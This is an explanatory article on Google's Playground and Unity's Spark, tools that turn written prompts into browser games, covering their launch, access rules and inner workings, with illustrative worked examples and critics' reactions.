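# Google Playground and Unity Spark: making games from written prompts

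## What Google and Unity announced, and what has been released

Google Playground is an experimental website where people can make video games by describing them in ordinary language, then play and share them. Unity Spark, from the game-software company Unity, serves the same purpose but gives users more of the tools that professional game developers use. It has its own site and also works through Playground. Neither product requires users to write code. Google and Unity announced both on 7 October 2026, together with a partnership to combine them.

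Instead of writing code, the user types a prompt, a written request that tells an AI model what to make or change. A Playground user might describe a game idea, an art style and some rules of play, and get back a playable demo, according to *Google's latest experiment lets you build games with just an idea* (Gangwar, 2026), published on the day of the launch.

Unity's usual customers, by contrast, build on a game engine, which is software that draws the picture, works out how objects fall and collide, plays the sound and reads the controls. Nearly every game needs these functions, so using an engine lets a studio spend its time on what is particular to its own game. The runtime is the part of the engine that runs the finished game on the player's phone, console or computer. Assets are the ready-made parts that fill a game, such as character models, textures, sounds and animations. Unity makes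 one of the best-known engines, for devices from phones to virtual-reality headsets. It also runs the Unity Asset Store, a marketplace where artists and programmers publish assets for other people's games.

Playground belongs to Google Labs, which Google describes as its home for AI experiments. The lab's other projects include a music studio and an assistant for running a busy household. Google has presented Playground as an experiment from the start. In the company's announcement, *Introducing Playground*, Karimzadehgan (2026) called it "a new experimental gaming platform". Li (2026), in *Google Labs announces 'Playground' for prompt-based game creation*, quoted its stated aim as making game creation "more approachable".

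### The joint release

Unity Japan published the full text of the joint press release in Japanese as *Google と Unity が新しい AI ゲームプラットフォームで提携* (2026) (roughly, "Google and Unity partner on a new AI game platform"). Takahashi (2026) quoted parts of the English wording in *Google Playground and Unity Spark*, on the trade site GamesBeat.

Google brings AI research and an audience to the partnership. Players sign in with a profile from Google Play Games, Google's existing games service. The profile gives them access to leaderboards, multiplayer matchmaking and community features. Google also promised to show outstanding Playground games across its own network, but it did not say where they would appear or how it would choose them.

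Unity contributes its engine and its experience of how people make games. The companies expected this to give Playground users sturdier game mechanics, better 3D graphics and the flexibility of the Unity runtime, while keeping the interface as simple as before. They intended creators to start with a short text prompt in Playground and move to Spark when their idea needs more than Playground can offer. They also hope that the attention good Playground games get in Google's showcase will encourage their makers to try Spark's more advanced tools.

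In their release, Google and Unity wrote of millions of new creators and billions of players. The headline of MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Playground,' Brings AI Gaming To 'Tens Of Millions' Creators* (2026) puts the number of creators higher, in the tens of millions. The billions are people who already use Google's products and whom Google could reach, but nobody had yet shown that they wanted to play games of this kind. Playground had only opened that day, and the companies published no count of its users.

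Unity also attached a legal notice warning that results could differ materially from its plans and that it accepted no general duty to update its forward-looking statements. Companies with shares on a US exchange routinely add such notices, so this one is not a sign that Unity privately doubts its plans, but much of the announcement is about the future. Google and Unity did not mention the price of either product, the financial terms between the two companies, a launch month for Spark, or any country other than the United States.

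### What opened on 7 October and what did not

Google opened Playground to adults in the United States on the day of the announcement. Unity Spark, and the version of Playground that includes it, were due later in the year. The coverage could give the impression that Playground itself was months away, because the release opens with the partnership, and so Takahashi's article begins with "a new, integrated gaming platform coming later this year".

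Games made on Playground in October did not yet run on Unity's engine. By the companies' own description, the Unity runtime comes to Playground with Spark. The launch site may have blurred this, because visitors could see examples of Unity and Playground working together weeks before they could make anything with the combination. Mobilegamer.biz's *Google reveals Playground, its AI-powered game-making platform* (2026) reports that Google hosted several of these demos on the site while Spark was still in testing, with a closed beta (a test release for people whom the company invites or approves) "coming soon".

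The companies' description of Spark causes some of the confusion. In the release they call it an expanded creation environment with Playground as its foundation, which sounds like an upgrade to Google's site. In the next sentence they call it an entirely new product that Unity is developing from scratch, which sounds like a separate program. Steininger (2026), in *Spark and Playground*, took the second view and presented two products, a general platform from Google and a tool for enthusiasts from Unity.

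The version of Spark that Unity has since put into testing mostly supports Steininger's description. Spark has its own website and login, and its users can publish to Unity Play, Unity's site for browser games, without using Playground. But users in the United States get access to Spark through Playground, so both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. A claim about "the Google and Unity platform" may refer to Playground alone, Spark alone, or Playground with Spark inside it, so it is safest to check which.

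### From the announcement to the beta

The main events, with one forerunner, run as follows.

- **January 2026.** Google released demos of Project Genie, which turns a prompt into a lightly interactive world. Playground follows on from these demos, by Mobilegamer.biz's account.
- **7 October 2026.** Google and Unity announced their partnership. Google opened Playground to US adults, and Unity's chief executive, Matt Bromberg, introduced Spark in a blog post.
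- **17 November 2026.** Kerr (2026), in *Unity acquires low-poly asset creator Synty Studios*, reported that Unity had bought Synty, a maker of simply modelled 3D assets, to supply Spark.
- **2 December 2026.** Spark was in closed beta, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity Spark, the firm’s AI game-making tool, is now in closed beta* (2026).
- **3 December 2026.** Google Labs announced another experimental game maker, Pillowfort.

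The December report is the best evidence on whether the companies released Spark on time. They had promised it for "later this year", and by 2 December people could use a test version, including through Playground. If the promise meant a product open to everyone, Unity still had to drop the invitation requirement in the few weeks left of 2026.

Pillowfort is newer than the Spark beta and easy to mistake for part of the same project, because it also comes from Google Labs, runs in a browser and turns ideas into 2D and 3D games. KBY Technologies' *Google Pillowfort* describes the differences. Pillowfort accepts hand-drawn sketches as well as written ideas, and Google describes exporting the finished game as one of its purposes. Google began the rollout in seven countries, not including the United Kingdom, for people aged 18 or over, with a waitlist for everyone else. Playground has separate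 access conditions.

### Who can use them

The conditions for Playground and for the Spark beta overlap, because one route into Spark runs through Playground.

| | Playground | Unity Spark (closed beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States at launch | United States through Playground; people elsewhere can request access on Unity's site |
| Age | 18 or over | 18 or over through Playground |
| Account | Google Play Games profile for leaderboards, matchmaking and community features | Unity ID to sign up; Google account to publish on Playground |
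| Subscription | Accounts differ | None mentioned in the beta report |
| Device | Games play in a browser on mobile or PC | Editor needs a desktop browser; games play on mobile or desktop |

A few of these entries are less certain than they look in a table. On its undated product page, *Playground*, Google Labs offers the platform in "select countries" without listing them. Google may have extended Playground beyond the United States, or the phrase may be standard wording. The second seems more likely, because on 2 December Mobilegamer.biz still named only US users as able to reach Spark through Playground.

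Spark's age limit is inferred from Playground's. Google and Unity set no separate minimum for Spark in the October release, so a different rule could apply to someone outside the United States who signs up directly with Unity.

It is also not quite clear whether US users need an invitation. Mobilegamer.biz described the beta as invite-only but added that people in the United States could get in through Playground. This probably means that Playground users there can skip the request form. Everyone else has to apply and wait for Unity's approval.

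Journalists disagreed about whether people had to pay to use Playground. Silva's article for the hardware site KitGuru, *Google announces Playground AI for prompt-based game creation*, said it was available to US adults "with a Google One membership", which is Google's paid package of online services and AI features. Mobilegamer.biz reported instead that Playground was live for US adults, and that Google had promised access "soon" for Google One subscribers. By that account, US adults didn't need a membership at launch, and membership would bring access later, perhaps in other countries, though Google gave no details of launches abroad. Gangwar's summary of the launch and the joint release mention only the country and the age limit.

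The access line on the Google Labs page reads "Subscription may be required," which is weaker than the firm requirement Silva describes but hard to reconcile with Playground being simply free. Google also promised Google One members access soon, which would have made little sense if they were the only people let in on 7 October. On balance, the evidence suggests that Silva's requirement did not apply to everyone who opened the site on launch day, but it does not show that a US adult can do everything on Playground without paying.

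The cost to users probably depends on whether they want to play games or create them. Google has to run its AI models for every prompt, which costs money each time, whereas a finished game in a browser costs it comparatively little. Google therefore has an obvious reason to make playing free and charge for creating games, or for creating them beyond some allowance. This is only a guess from the economics. Google's access line covers Playground as a whole, so it is equally consistent with a fee for creators and a fee for everyone. A US adult will meet the country and age conditions but may not get unlimited free creation.

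## How Playground turns a description into a game

Playground starts with a chat box, which reads "Describe a game to start building" in the promotional picture at the top of GadgetBond's *Google launches Playground for AI-powered game creation* (2026). The user types a first prompt, plays the game it generates, types what should change, and plays the new version.

Any adult in the US can play games on the site, but Google is rolling out the ability to create them in tiers based on Google One membership, as Gangwar reported on launch day. This clears up most of the confusion over payment, but what each tier allows, such as how many games or prompts a member gets, is still unclear.

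### Choosing where to start

A creator can pick a genre or start from scratch. Google Labs gives trivia, racing and tower defence (where the player places defences to stop waves of enemies) as examples of popular genres. According to Silva, Playground also has guided templates and starter prompts, and in some genres the creator can choose between single-player and multiplayer.

Choosing a genre saves the creator a lot of description. Racing, for example, implies a track, vehicles, a finish line and a way to decide who won. A creator who starts from a blank project has to make those decisions or leave them to the AI. Google may also have built some of the underlying systems for each genre in advance. The limit on multiplayer is some evidence of this, because a multiplayer game has to keep several players' devices in sync, which is hard to build afresh for every prompt. But Google may have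 had other reasons for the limit.

One example is *Snooze Jump*, a game on Google's product page made by a user called UndyingParable124. It is a platformer, a game about jumping between ledges, which in this case are clouds in a dream. It has a relaxing Normal Mode and a more tense Speedrun Mode, in which players typically race to finish as fast as they can. The user's prompts are not public, so every prompt, number and internal step given for *Snooze Jump* below is illustrative.

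The first prompt might have been: "Make a 2D platformer where a sleepy child in pyjamas jumps up from cloud to cloud, with a purple night sky and gentle music. The game ends if the child falls off the bottom of the screen."

This is enough for a person to picture the game, but it leaves out most of what a computer needs, such as how high the child jumps, how far apart the clouds are, whether they move, which key makes the child jump, and what a player on a phone presses instead. Playground has to fill in all of these details before anyone can play. A short prompt can therefore produce a complete game, but the game may differ from the one its creator had in mind.

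### From the prompt to the first playable version

Li reported that Playground uses three families of Google models, Gemini, Nano Banana and Lyria, and what Google calls a "custom harness". According to a summary of Google's models from AI Engineer's 2026 European conference, Gemini handles conversation and reasoning, Nano Banana makes images and Lyria makes music.

**Gemini** produces text, including program code, and is the only one of the three that could plausibly write the rules of the game. For *Snooze Jump*, these would include a loop that runs many times a second to read the controls, move the child, check whether the child's feet have touched a cloud, and redraw the scene. The code would also record whether the player is still climbing, has fallen or has reached the top.

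**Nano Banana** generates and edits pictures. Breuer (2025) wrote in *10 examples of Nano Banana* that it can keep a person or pet looking the same from one edit to the next, and suggested turning a pet into a video-game character. Games depend on this consistency. The child in *Snooze Jump* needs separate pictures for standing, jumping and falling, and if the pyjamas changed colour between them, the child would seem to flicker with every jump.

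**Lyria** generates music. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a recent version, Lyria 3, as a latent diffusion model. This kind of model starts with random noise in a compressed form, removes the noise in steps guided by the written request, and expands the result into sound. Users can specify the instruments, style, era, tempo and dynamics, and they get 30 seconds of audio. Lyria 3 can also make instrumental pieces, according to Google's *Gemini で音楽生成* (roughly, "Generating music in Gemini"). Google presents the tool there as a fun way for people to express themselves, not as a way to make musical masterpieces. A 30-second lullaby would suit *Snooze Jump*, though it would play six times if a player took three minutes to reach the top.

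A harness is the software around the models. It gives them instructions and tools, passes the output of one to another, and assembles the pieces. Google has not published the design of Playground's harness, but for *Snooze Jump* a harness of the usual kind could work like this:

1. It adds Google's standing instructions to the user's prompt, for example that the game must run in a phone's browser and respond to touch.
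2. Gemini writes a plan, with the objects in the game, the rules, the controls, and a list of the pictures and music it needs.
3. The harness sends the picture requests to Nano Banana and the music request to Lyria, and stores the files that come back.
4. Gemini writes the code, which refers to those files by name.
5. The harness loads the code and files together. If the program crashes, the harness can send the error message to Gemini for a repair before the user sees anything.

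Much of the quality of the result depends on these joins. For example, if the code expects a picture of the child with a transparent background but Nano Banana returns one with a white background, the player sees a white rectangle around the hopping child, even though each model has done a reasonable job. A good harness would check for this and remove the background. Two products built on the same models can therefore differ a lot, so the models' names alone are weak evidence of how well Playground works.

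Google had already combined these models in Infinite Scaler, a game shown before its annual developer conference. *How we used Gemini to build Google I/O 2026* describes it as a game in which players competed and generated the levels as they played. Gemini, Nano Banana and Lyria 3 were among the tools used for that part of the show. Google's own staff put the tools together for Infinite Scaler, whereas Playground's harness has to do this for people who may not know what can go wrong.

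As far as the public record shows, Google has not disclosed the versions of the three models, the programming language of the finished games, how much the harness tests a game before showing it, or whether Gemini writes each game from scratch or fills in a template. Nor has it explained what produces short sound effects, such as the noise of a jump, or the objects in Playground's 3D games. Lyria makes music, and Nano Banana makes flat pictures. The 3D shapes may come from the code, which can build simple objects out of boxes and other solids. The "solid polygon tanks" in Polygon Pazer, another game on Google's page, fit that explanation but don't prove it.

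### Changing the game with further prompts

The first version is a draft, and users can change its physics, graphics and rules with follow-up prompts. Silva's example is adding a double jump, a second jump in mid-air that lets the character reach higher platforms. A double jump suits *Snooze Jump* well, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out what has to change inside the game.

A simple platformer stores the character's takeoff speed and the strength of gravity. The height of a jump is the speed squared, divided by twice the gravity. If the child leaves a cloud at 600 pixels per second and gravity is 1,500 pixels per second squared, the jump reaches 600² ÷ (2 × 1,500) = 120 pixels. If the next cloud is 150 pixels up, the player cannot reach it or finish the game, even though the program runs without errors.

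The creator sees only that the child keeps falling short, and might type, "Let me jump again in mid-air." Gemini could add a counter to the code. Landing on a cloud sets the counter to two, each jump subtracts one, and the jump button does nothing at zero. A second jump at the same speed, made at the top of the first, adds another 120 pixels, so the child can climb 240 pixels and easily reach the cloud.

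A different request would also fix the problem. If the creator types "make the jumping feel floatier, like a dream", Gemini might lower gravity to 1,000. One jump now reaches 180 pixels, which is also enough, but the child stays in the air for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8 and so drifts 50% farther sideways. This makes gaps that used to need care easy to cross, which the creator didn't ask for, and they may need another prompt to move the clouds apart.

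Speedrun Mode would require several additions to the program, not just a changed number: a clock that starts with the first move and stops at the top, a menu for choosing the mode, and somewhere to keep the best time. If the creator wants a leaderboard, it has to rank the lowest time first, because code written for points would put the slowest climber at the top. The best argument for the chat method is that a creator with no programming experience can spot this mistake by playing and describe it in ordinary words. Its weakness is that the creator has to notice the mistake, and some mistakes appear only on another device or after an hour of play.

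Google has not explained whether Playground applies a change by editing only the relevant lines or by having Gemini rewrite the whole program. Editing takes less computation and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. Rewriting can clean up messy code, but it may also alter things the creator liked but didn't mention.

Remixing means changing something that already exists. The launch coverage describes this for starter prompts, which are ready-made game descriptions that Google supplies and the user alters. A hypothetical starter prompt about a frog leaping up a waterfall could become something like *Snooze Jump* if the user swapped the frog for a sleepy child and the rocks for clouds. The prompt already covers the controls and how to win, so the user only has to change what should be different. However, games that start from the same prompt are likely to play alike, even if they look different.

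### Stored games and world models

Playground is easy to confuse with Project Genie, another Google tool that turns a prompt into something playable. Project Genie uses a world model, an AI model that generates an explorable scene moment by moment in response to the player's actions. It grew out of a model called Genie 3 (Android Authority, *Make a video game where you play as your own cat*, 2026). Google released Project Genie on 29 January 2026, initially only to US subscribers to AI Ultra, one of its paid plans.

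A Project Genie user describes a world and a character in words or pictures. Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, makes a preview image before the user explores the world, according to Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'*. The AI builds the surroundings as the player runs, swims, flies or drives through them, according to *Google’s Project Genie turns text prompts into playable game worlds*, from the electronics retailer Croma.

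In a conventional game, the program keeps a list of facts called the state: where the child is, how fast the child is moving, how much time has passed. Many times a second it applies fixed rules:

new state = rules(old state, player's input)

It then draws a picture from the new state. A world model in its pure form has no such list and no written rules. It has learned from examples how scenes tend to change, and it predicts the next picture directly:

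next picture = model(prompt, earlier pictures, player's input)

If a character walks towards a door, the model draws the door larger because doors in its training examples grew larger in that situation. The model does not store the door as an object with a position. Most of the practical differences between the two methods follow from this.

| | Game built from stored rules and assets | Output of a world model |
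|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A cloud stays where the program put it unless a rule moves it | The model must redraw a place when the player comes back, and may draw it differently |
| Saved state | A short list of values restores the game exactly | The system must keep earlier pictures or the model's memory of them |
| Scoring | The program counts points and time exactly | A score on the screen is part of the picture, so reliable scoring needs separate software |
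| Editing | The creator can change one rule or picture and keep the rest | A new prompt can change the whole scene, and there is no single rule to correct |
| Computing cost | AI runs while someone creates or edits; the player's device can run the game | AI runs for as long as someone plays |

The difference in cost grows with the audience. At 30 pictures a second, a thousand people who each play for ten minutes see 18 million pictures. A world model has to generate all of them on expensive hardware. Players' own phones and laptops can draw the pictures for a stored game, so a free gallery with a large audience is far cheaper to run with stored games.

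World models have the advantage that nobody has to foresee what the player will do. In *Snooze Jump*, the child cannot dive into a cloud and swim around in it unless someone has added a rule for swimming, whereas a world model may produce a believable version without one. The January release of Project Genie was limited in this respect. GamingOnLinux's *Google's Project Genie experiment allows creating interactive worlds with generative AI* (2026) reported that the prototype left out a feature Google had shown earlier, events that a user could prompt while exploring.

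The evidence clearly suggests that Playground games are stored programs. Li's list of models does not include Genie, although Genie is the model Google offers for interactive worlds. Both Playground and Project Genie use Nano Banana, but that doesn't mean they work the same way. Project Genie uses it to make the preview of a world, whereas a stored game would use its pictures as assets. Playground's features also fit stored rules much better. Summit Swoop, a snowboarding game on Google's page, has a strict timer on its score multiplier, and other games support leaderboards and multiplayer. All of these need exact values that a program can keep and compare. The planned link with Unity's runtime would also make little sense for games with no stored program to run.

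Google does not appear to have stated outright that Playground writes and stores code, but it is hard to see how else the games on its page could work as described. Google's video site YouTube is more direct about a similar tool. Its sign-up page, *New! Playables Builder Beta*, invites people to "convert your imagination into code simply by typing". This is only supporting evidence, because it describes a different product. Mobilegamer.biz presented Playground as following on from Project Genie, but the connection is one of purpose, and Playground is not a bigger version of the same technology.

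### How well the games work

Google's central claim is that people can make custom games "in minutes". The product page shows the process in short videos labelled "Screen images simulated", so they are not evidence of how long a real user waits. The games on the page are better evidence because visitors can play them. They include a stacking game with simulated physics, a 3D spelling puzzle and a tank battle between teams of three. The tank battle is labelled single-player, so the program presumably has to control the other five tanks. These games show that Playground can produce a varied set of games, but Google chose them for display, so they don't show how many attempts failed or how many follow-up prompts each success took.

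The journalist Eric Hal Schwartz tested Playground independently for TechRadar's *I tried Google's new AI game generator and made two games*, published two days after the launch. Schwartz cannot program, so he is the kind of user Google has in mind. He made two games within minutes and was impressed, but he questioned whether he would want to play them and didn't think professional developers needed to worry yet. His test supports Google's claim about speed but gives much less support to any claim about quality.

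Two games are too few to estimate how often Playground works. A tool that failed half the time would still produce two working games out of two one time in four. Schwartz also chose his own ideas, and other ideas might have gone better or worse.

The newsletter NanoBits describes another test, in which its writer used Gemini alone to make several small browser games, each from a single prompt with a little adjustment. One was Hangman, with animations, an on-screen keyboard that greyed out used letters, and a word list in the game's file, which the writer edited directly to add some words about AI. The test shows that Gemini can write small working games without Playground's harness. But it was an informal trial by an enthusiast, and Hangman is an easy game to generate because its rules are short and familiar, and it has no physics to tune and no levels that might be impossible to complete.

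Neither test measured a success rate. To measure one, testers would have to choose a varied set of prompts in advance, run each several times, and have people play every game to the end. They would also have to define "playable". The easiest standard is that the game loads and responds to the controls. A stricter one is that a player can win, lose and start again without anything breaking, and the strictest is that people choose to play it a second time. A model could score very well on the easiest standard and poorly on the strictest, so a percentage of "playable games" would mean little without the definition used.

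The harness can check some of this automatically, such as whether a program has crashed or a picture is missing. With more effort, it can simulate a player to test whether the top cloud is within reach. It's much harder to check automatically whether the climb is enjoyable, which was the point Schwartz had doubts about.

Long conversations add another source of failure because each change can break something that worked before. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of follow-up prompts leave the rest of the game intact and that failures are independent. The chance of making ten changes without breaking anything is then 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. Creators can ask for repairs, so the share of games that end up broken could be lower than 40 per cent. Still, tests of first versions, or of games made in a few minutes, will tend to miss the problems of people who spend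 a whole weekend on one game. Google and Unity hope these people will move on to Spark.

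## What Unity Spark adds

In Spark, as in Playground, the creator describes a game, plays it and asks for changes. But the game runs on Unity's engine, its art comes from the Unity Asset Store, and the creator has tools besides a chat box. Unity's launch trailer shows two people, Mari and Theo, making a science-fiction shooter called *Space Corridor*. Unity has not published the game's inner workings, so the speeds, sizes and settings given for it below are illustrative.

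### What the engine supplies

A web browser can draw 3D scenes without Unity, and Playground already has 3D games such as the tank battle Polygon Pazer. But an engine like Unity leaves the AI much less to write, because it comes with tested code for gravity, collisions and the camera. For a small browser game, the AI may have to write that code itself, perhaps with help from free code libraries.

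Drawing the scene is called rendering. A 3D soldier is a mesh, a shell of small triangles with images called textures wrapped around it. At 60 frames a second, the engine has less than 17 milliseconds per frame to work out which triangles the camera can see and how the corridor's lamps light each one. If Theo wants a power cut, he only needs to dim the lamps, and the engine draws everything darker without new artwork. In a 2D game like *Snooze Jump*, where the night sky is probably a painted picture, turning night into morning would take another picture.

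Physics is harder to write from scratch than it looks. By default, Unity updates its physics 50 times a second. Suppose the soldier fires a bolt at a drone half a metre wide, and the bolt travels at 100 metres a second. It moves 2 metres between updates, so it can be in front of the drone at one update and behind it at the next. Code that only checks for an overlap at each update would register about one hit in four, even with perfect aim (0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25). Unity has a setting that checks the whole path between updates and catches the hits that this code misses. An AI model writing its own collision code would have to account for the problem. If it didn't, the gun would be unreliable and the creator might not know why.

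Most 3D characters have a hidden skeleton. An animator sets it in a series of poses, and the engine bends the mesh to match and blends one movement into the next, so the soldier doesn't snap from a walk into a kick. Unity can also apply a movement made for one human-shaped skeleton to another, which is useful for Spark because the character and the animation may come from different artists. But the feet will still slide along the floor if the soldier travels down the corridor faster than the legs are stepping, and somebody has to notice and match the speeds.

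Unity's way of organising a game also helps with complicated rules. Everything in a scene is an object with components attached. A drone might have one component for flying, one for health and one for shooting, and an alien that walks can reuse the health component without the flying one. Fifty drones can share a template, and a change to the template changes all fifty. A long project built this way should have fewer accidental breakages than one long program, because a request about flying need not change the code for health. That is a reason to expect fewer breakages in Spark than in Playground, but Unity has published no figures to confirm it.

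A Unity game has to include the runtime to run in a browser. Unity's established method translates the game's code into WebAssembly, a compact format that browsers run quickly, and draws the graphics through WebGL, a standard that gives web pages access to the device's graphics chip. Spark probably uses this method or a similar one. Its games can be published on Unity Play, which already accepted WebGL versions of games from the main editor, according to Unity's *Make a game in your browser*.

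The player's device draws the game and runs the physics, but the player first has to wait for the download. A 30-megabyte game takes 12 seconds to download on a 20-megabit-per-second connection, and detailed 3D art can easily make a game bigger than that. Phones also tend to give a browser less memory than PCs do. A Spark game could look much better than a Playground game and still lose players who won't wait for it to load.

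### From a six-word prompt to a shared game

The fullest description of someone using Spark comes from a hostile article on the games site Kotaku, *Unity Spark Promises To Let You Vibe Code Your 'Dream Game'* (Walker, 2026). Walker thought the *Space Corridor* trailer was dreadful but described what happens on screen step by step.

Mari begins with a six-word prompt for a corridor shooter set in space. Spark first proposes art: a corridor for a place it calls Station K-7, a player character, and props to take cover behind. A click adds them to the project, and a soldier appears in a large blue corridor under the game's title. The clearest difference from Playground is that Spark fetches art from the Asset Store and credits the artists, while Playground generates its pictures. Unity has emphasized this use of artists' work, as the game researcher Mike Cook observed in *The best thing you can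 do for the future of videogames* (2026).

Cook also described Playground as one of the technologies behind Spark, which is consistent with the companies' joint release calling it the foundation of Spark. Cook's description doesn't specify which of Google's models write a Spark game's code or whether Unity adds any models of its own.

Mari and Theo then edit the project together by chat. Theo adds a drone, Mari suggests aliens instead, and an alien appears. When they press play, it staggers towards the soldier. Theo asks for it to explode. The soldier shoots and the alien vanishes, but Walker saw no explosion. To make the alien explode, the game has to detect the hit, remove the alien, show fire and debris, play a sound and perhaps knock over whatever stands nearby. In the trailer, Spark seems to have done the first two.

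Next, Theo asks for a tool to control the lighting, and Spark makes a panel with three presets: a bright one for editing, one that imitates a power failure, and a warm, cosy one. This may be the most useful thing in the trailer, because it addresses a weakness of prompts. A creator who asks for "floatier" jumping has to wait for the AI and may get too much or too little. With a gravity slider, they could try ten values in a minute and stop at the one that felt right. The trailer shows only the lighting panel, so it is unclear how far users can go in making such tools.

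The trailer then shows flowcharts, task bars and screens full of asset descriptions in about seven seconds. A flowchart is a natural way to show a rule, such as "if the drone's health reaches zero, remove it and add ten points", to someone who cannot read code. It isn't clear whether Spark's users can edit the charts or only look at them. Walker mocked this part for looking more like hard work than prompting, but his remark is also some evidence that Spark has more depth than a chat box.

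Finally, Mari and Theo press Share. In the beta, creators can publish to Playground or Unity Play. Mobilegamer.biz reported that neither creators nor players have to download or export a file. Unity presents Unity Play as a site for both beginners and experienced developers, so a Spark game may appear alongside professional work there.

Spark's editor needs a desktop browser, but the finished games also run on phones, so creators use a mouse and keyboard to make games that many people will play on a touchscreen. Shooters are hard to control by touch because the player has to move, aim and fire at once. Spark may add touch controls automatically, but Unity has not promised this, so creators would be wise to try their games on a phone before sharing them.

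### Spark and the main Unity editor

Developers install the main Unity editor on their own computers. They use it to arrange scenes, write code in C#, and produce versions of the game for different devices. Unity lists more than 25 supported platforms, while Spark games run in browsers.

Spark and Unity's main editor both have AI. Unity AI, which GamesBeat's *Unity launches Unity AI into open beta* describes, is built into the editor and takes account of how the developer's project is organised. It saves time for people who already know how to make a game. Spark is for people who don't, and it has to make many of the decisions that developers would make themselves.

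Unity has another simplified editor, Unity Studio, which is easy to confuse with Spark because it runs in a browser and requires no coding. It left beta earlier this year. Teams use it to make interactive 3D applications, not specifically games. Digital Production's *Unity ships Unity Studio for in-browser 3D* (2026) describes it as a simpler counterpart to the main editor, which is still used for complex work. A Studio user might import a machine's engineering drawings and turn them into a model that customers can explore.

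It is unclear whether a project can move from Spark into the main editor, because neither the joint release nor the beta report mentions a way to do this. Unity has offered such a route in other tools. According to Unity's documentation, creators can export a Studio project to the main editor when it outgrows the browser. Struckd, an earlier Unity tool for people new to making games, also had an exporter, as Carter reported for the trade site Game Developer. The beta report does note that publishing a Spark game needs no file export, but that remark is about ease of sharing and doesn't settle whether creators can take their projects elsewhere.

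The answer matters most to people whose games do well. Suppose *Space Corridor* became popular and Mari wanted to sell it on a console or hire a programmer to add a feature Spark couldn't build. If she could export the project, she could hand it over. Otherwise, the programmer would have to rebuild the game from what they could see on screen, and Mari would need to obtain the assets again on whatever terms applied.

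A developer can also upload a finished browser game from the main editor to Unity Play, where it appears on the same site as games made with Spark. The upload includes the finished game but not the project used to make it, so it does not mean that Spark can open and edit the game.

### What the closed beta contains

By 2 December the beta had the main features that Google and Unity had described in October. The table compares Mobilegamer.biz's report on the beta with Unity's launch material and the October release, as Unity Japan published it.

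| October | Closed beta, 2 December |
|---|---|
| Games from prompts, in a browser, without coding | Available |
| Art from the Unity Asset Store | Direct connection to characters, environments, effects and sounds |
| Publishing on Playground | Available, with Unity Play as a second outlet |
| Distribution on multiple platforms | Mobile and desktop browsers |
| Professional-grade game mechanics and high-quality 3D | No independent test |
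| Several people editing together, as in the trailer | Not mentioned |
| Leaderboards and multiplayer matchmaking | Not mentioned for Spark games |

The features in the last two rows may exist, since the report is short and could have left them out. Multiplayer is the one to check first, because it is hard to build and the companies promised matchmaking from the start of the service.

Under the heading "Multiple platforms," the October release describes reaching players through Google's products and easy publishing tools. Readers could easily take the heading to mean consoles and app stores, since Unity is known for supporting many devices. A game that opens in a browser on both phones and PCs does run on multiple platforms in a modest sense, but a creator who hoped to sell a game in an app store would be disappointed.

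No journalist seems to have published a hands-on test of Spark by early December. TechRadar tested Playground in October, before Spark was open to anyone outside Unity. So there is no independent evidence of how long Spark takes to produce a first version, how often its changes work, or how well its games run on an ordinary phone. The trailer is no substitute for a test, because Unity chose the example and cut out the waiting.

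Unity does not appear to have published any usage limits either, such as a monthly number of prompts or a maximum project size. A limit is likely eventually, because each prompt costs money to process. A tight one would be hardest on the patient creators Unity most wants to attract, since someone who spends a month polishing a game could use hundreds of prompts, while a quick game might need only five.

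### Original games and quick copies

Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, anticipated the complaint that Spark would produce many poor imitations. In the blog post that Takahashi quoted, he wrote that Spark "isn't about 'one-shotting'", or getting a whole game from a single prompt. He argued that having an AI copy an existing game no more makes someone Hideo Kojima, the designer of *Metal Gear Solid*, than retyping the opening of *War and Peace* makes them Tolstoy. He wanted people to make something distinctive that was worth polishing.

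Bromberg had in mind players who have spent a thousand hours in one genre and know what it lacks, graphic artists who can't code, and modders, who make altered versions of existing games. They already have ideas or skills and are missing only the technical part. He told the newsletter Game File that Spark was "not going to be for everyone", because many people lack the patience and ambition to make something real. *Google and Unity Introduce AI Game Creation Platforms* (Orwell, 2026) quotes the remark.

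This is slightly at odds with the joint release, in which the companies wrote of millions of new creators and of opening game-making to anyone with an idea. Both can be true if Spark removes the need for skill but not for effort. But then far fewer people may finish a good game than try to, and most of the "millions" would be people who stopped after a few prompts.

Bromberg's argument also conflates how quickly a game is made with how original it is, though a single prompt can contain a new idea and a team can spend a year on a careful copy. His Tolstoy comparison is a good argument against copying, but it does not show that quick games are worthless or that slow ones are original. He also did not describe any rule that would stop someone from publishing the first version Spark gives them, and neither the joint release nor the beta report mentions one.

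GamesRadar+'s *Asking the AI to reproduce a game that has already been made* accepts his point about Kojima but doubts that Spark encourages the patience he wants. It first cites Spark's slogan, "Prompt it. Perfect it. Publish it.", which it takes as an invitation to release a game quickly. The slogan is weak evidence, since its middle step is the refinement that Bromberg talks about.

Its second objection is better. The article argues that because Spark builds with ready-made assets, the results will at the very least be "asset flips", players' name for games thrown together from bought parts with little added. Professional studios buy assets too, and a game with bought assets can still be original in its rules, levels or story. But studios usually alter what they buy and mix it with their own work. If a thousand people ask Spark for a space shooter and most accept the first soldier it offers,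 hundreds of games will have the same hero.

The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether users can bring in their own art. The beta report names only the Asset Store as a source of art, and so does Bromberg in the remarks that Takahashi quoted. If Spark doesn't accept uploads, the graphic artist makes little sense as one of Bromberg's three examples of an ideal user, because an artist who has to use other people's characters can hardly bring their own vision to life.

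Plunkett (2026) attacked the trailer in *Unity's New AI Thing Is A Soulless Joke*, an article for the games site Aftermath. He thought it looked terrible even though Unity had picked the example, and he blamed the animation and lighting more than the store's characters and textures. Walker separately called the walking animation abysmal and noticed that the drone didn't react when the soldier shot it. Both critics found similar faults in how the parts fit together, which is the work Spark is supposed to do. More prompts or a later version could fix these faults. One trailer is far from enough evidence for Plunkett's prediction that AI products will always look bad.

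Plunkett also objected to the choice of a corridor shooter, when Unity could have shown anything. The choice is practical in one way, since viewers recognise the genre at once and can follow a short video about it. But he is right to object, because Bromberg had promised a tool for people who know exactly what their favourite genre is missing, and the trailer never shows what corridor shooters were missing or how *Space Corridor* supplies it.

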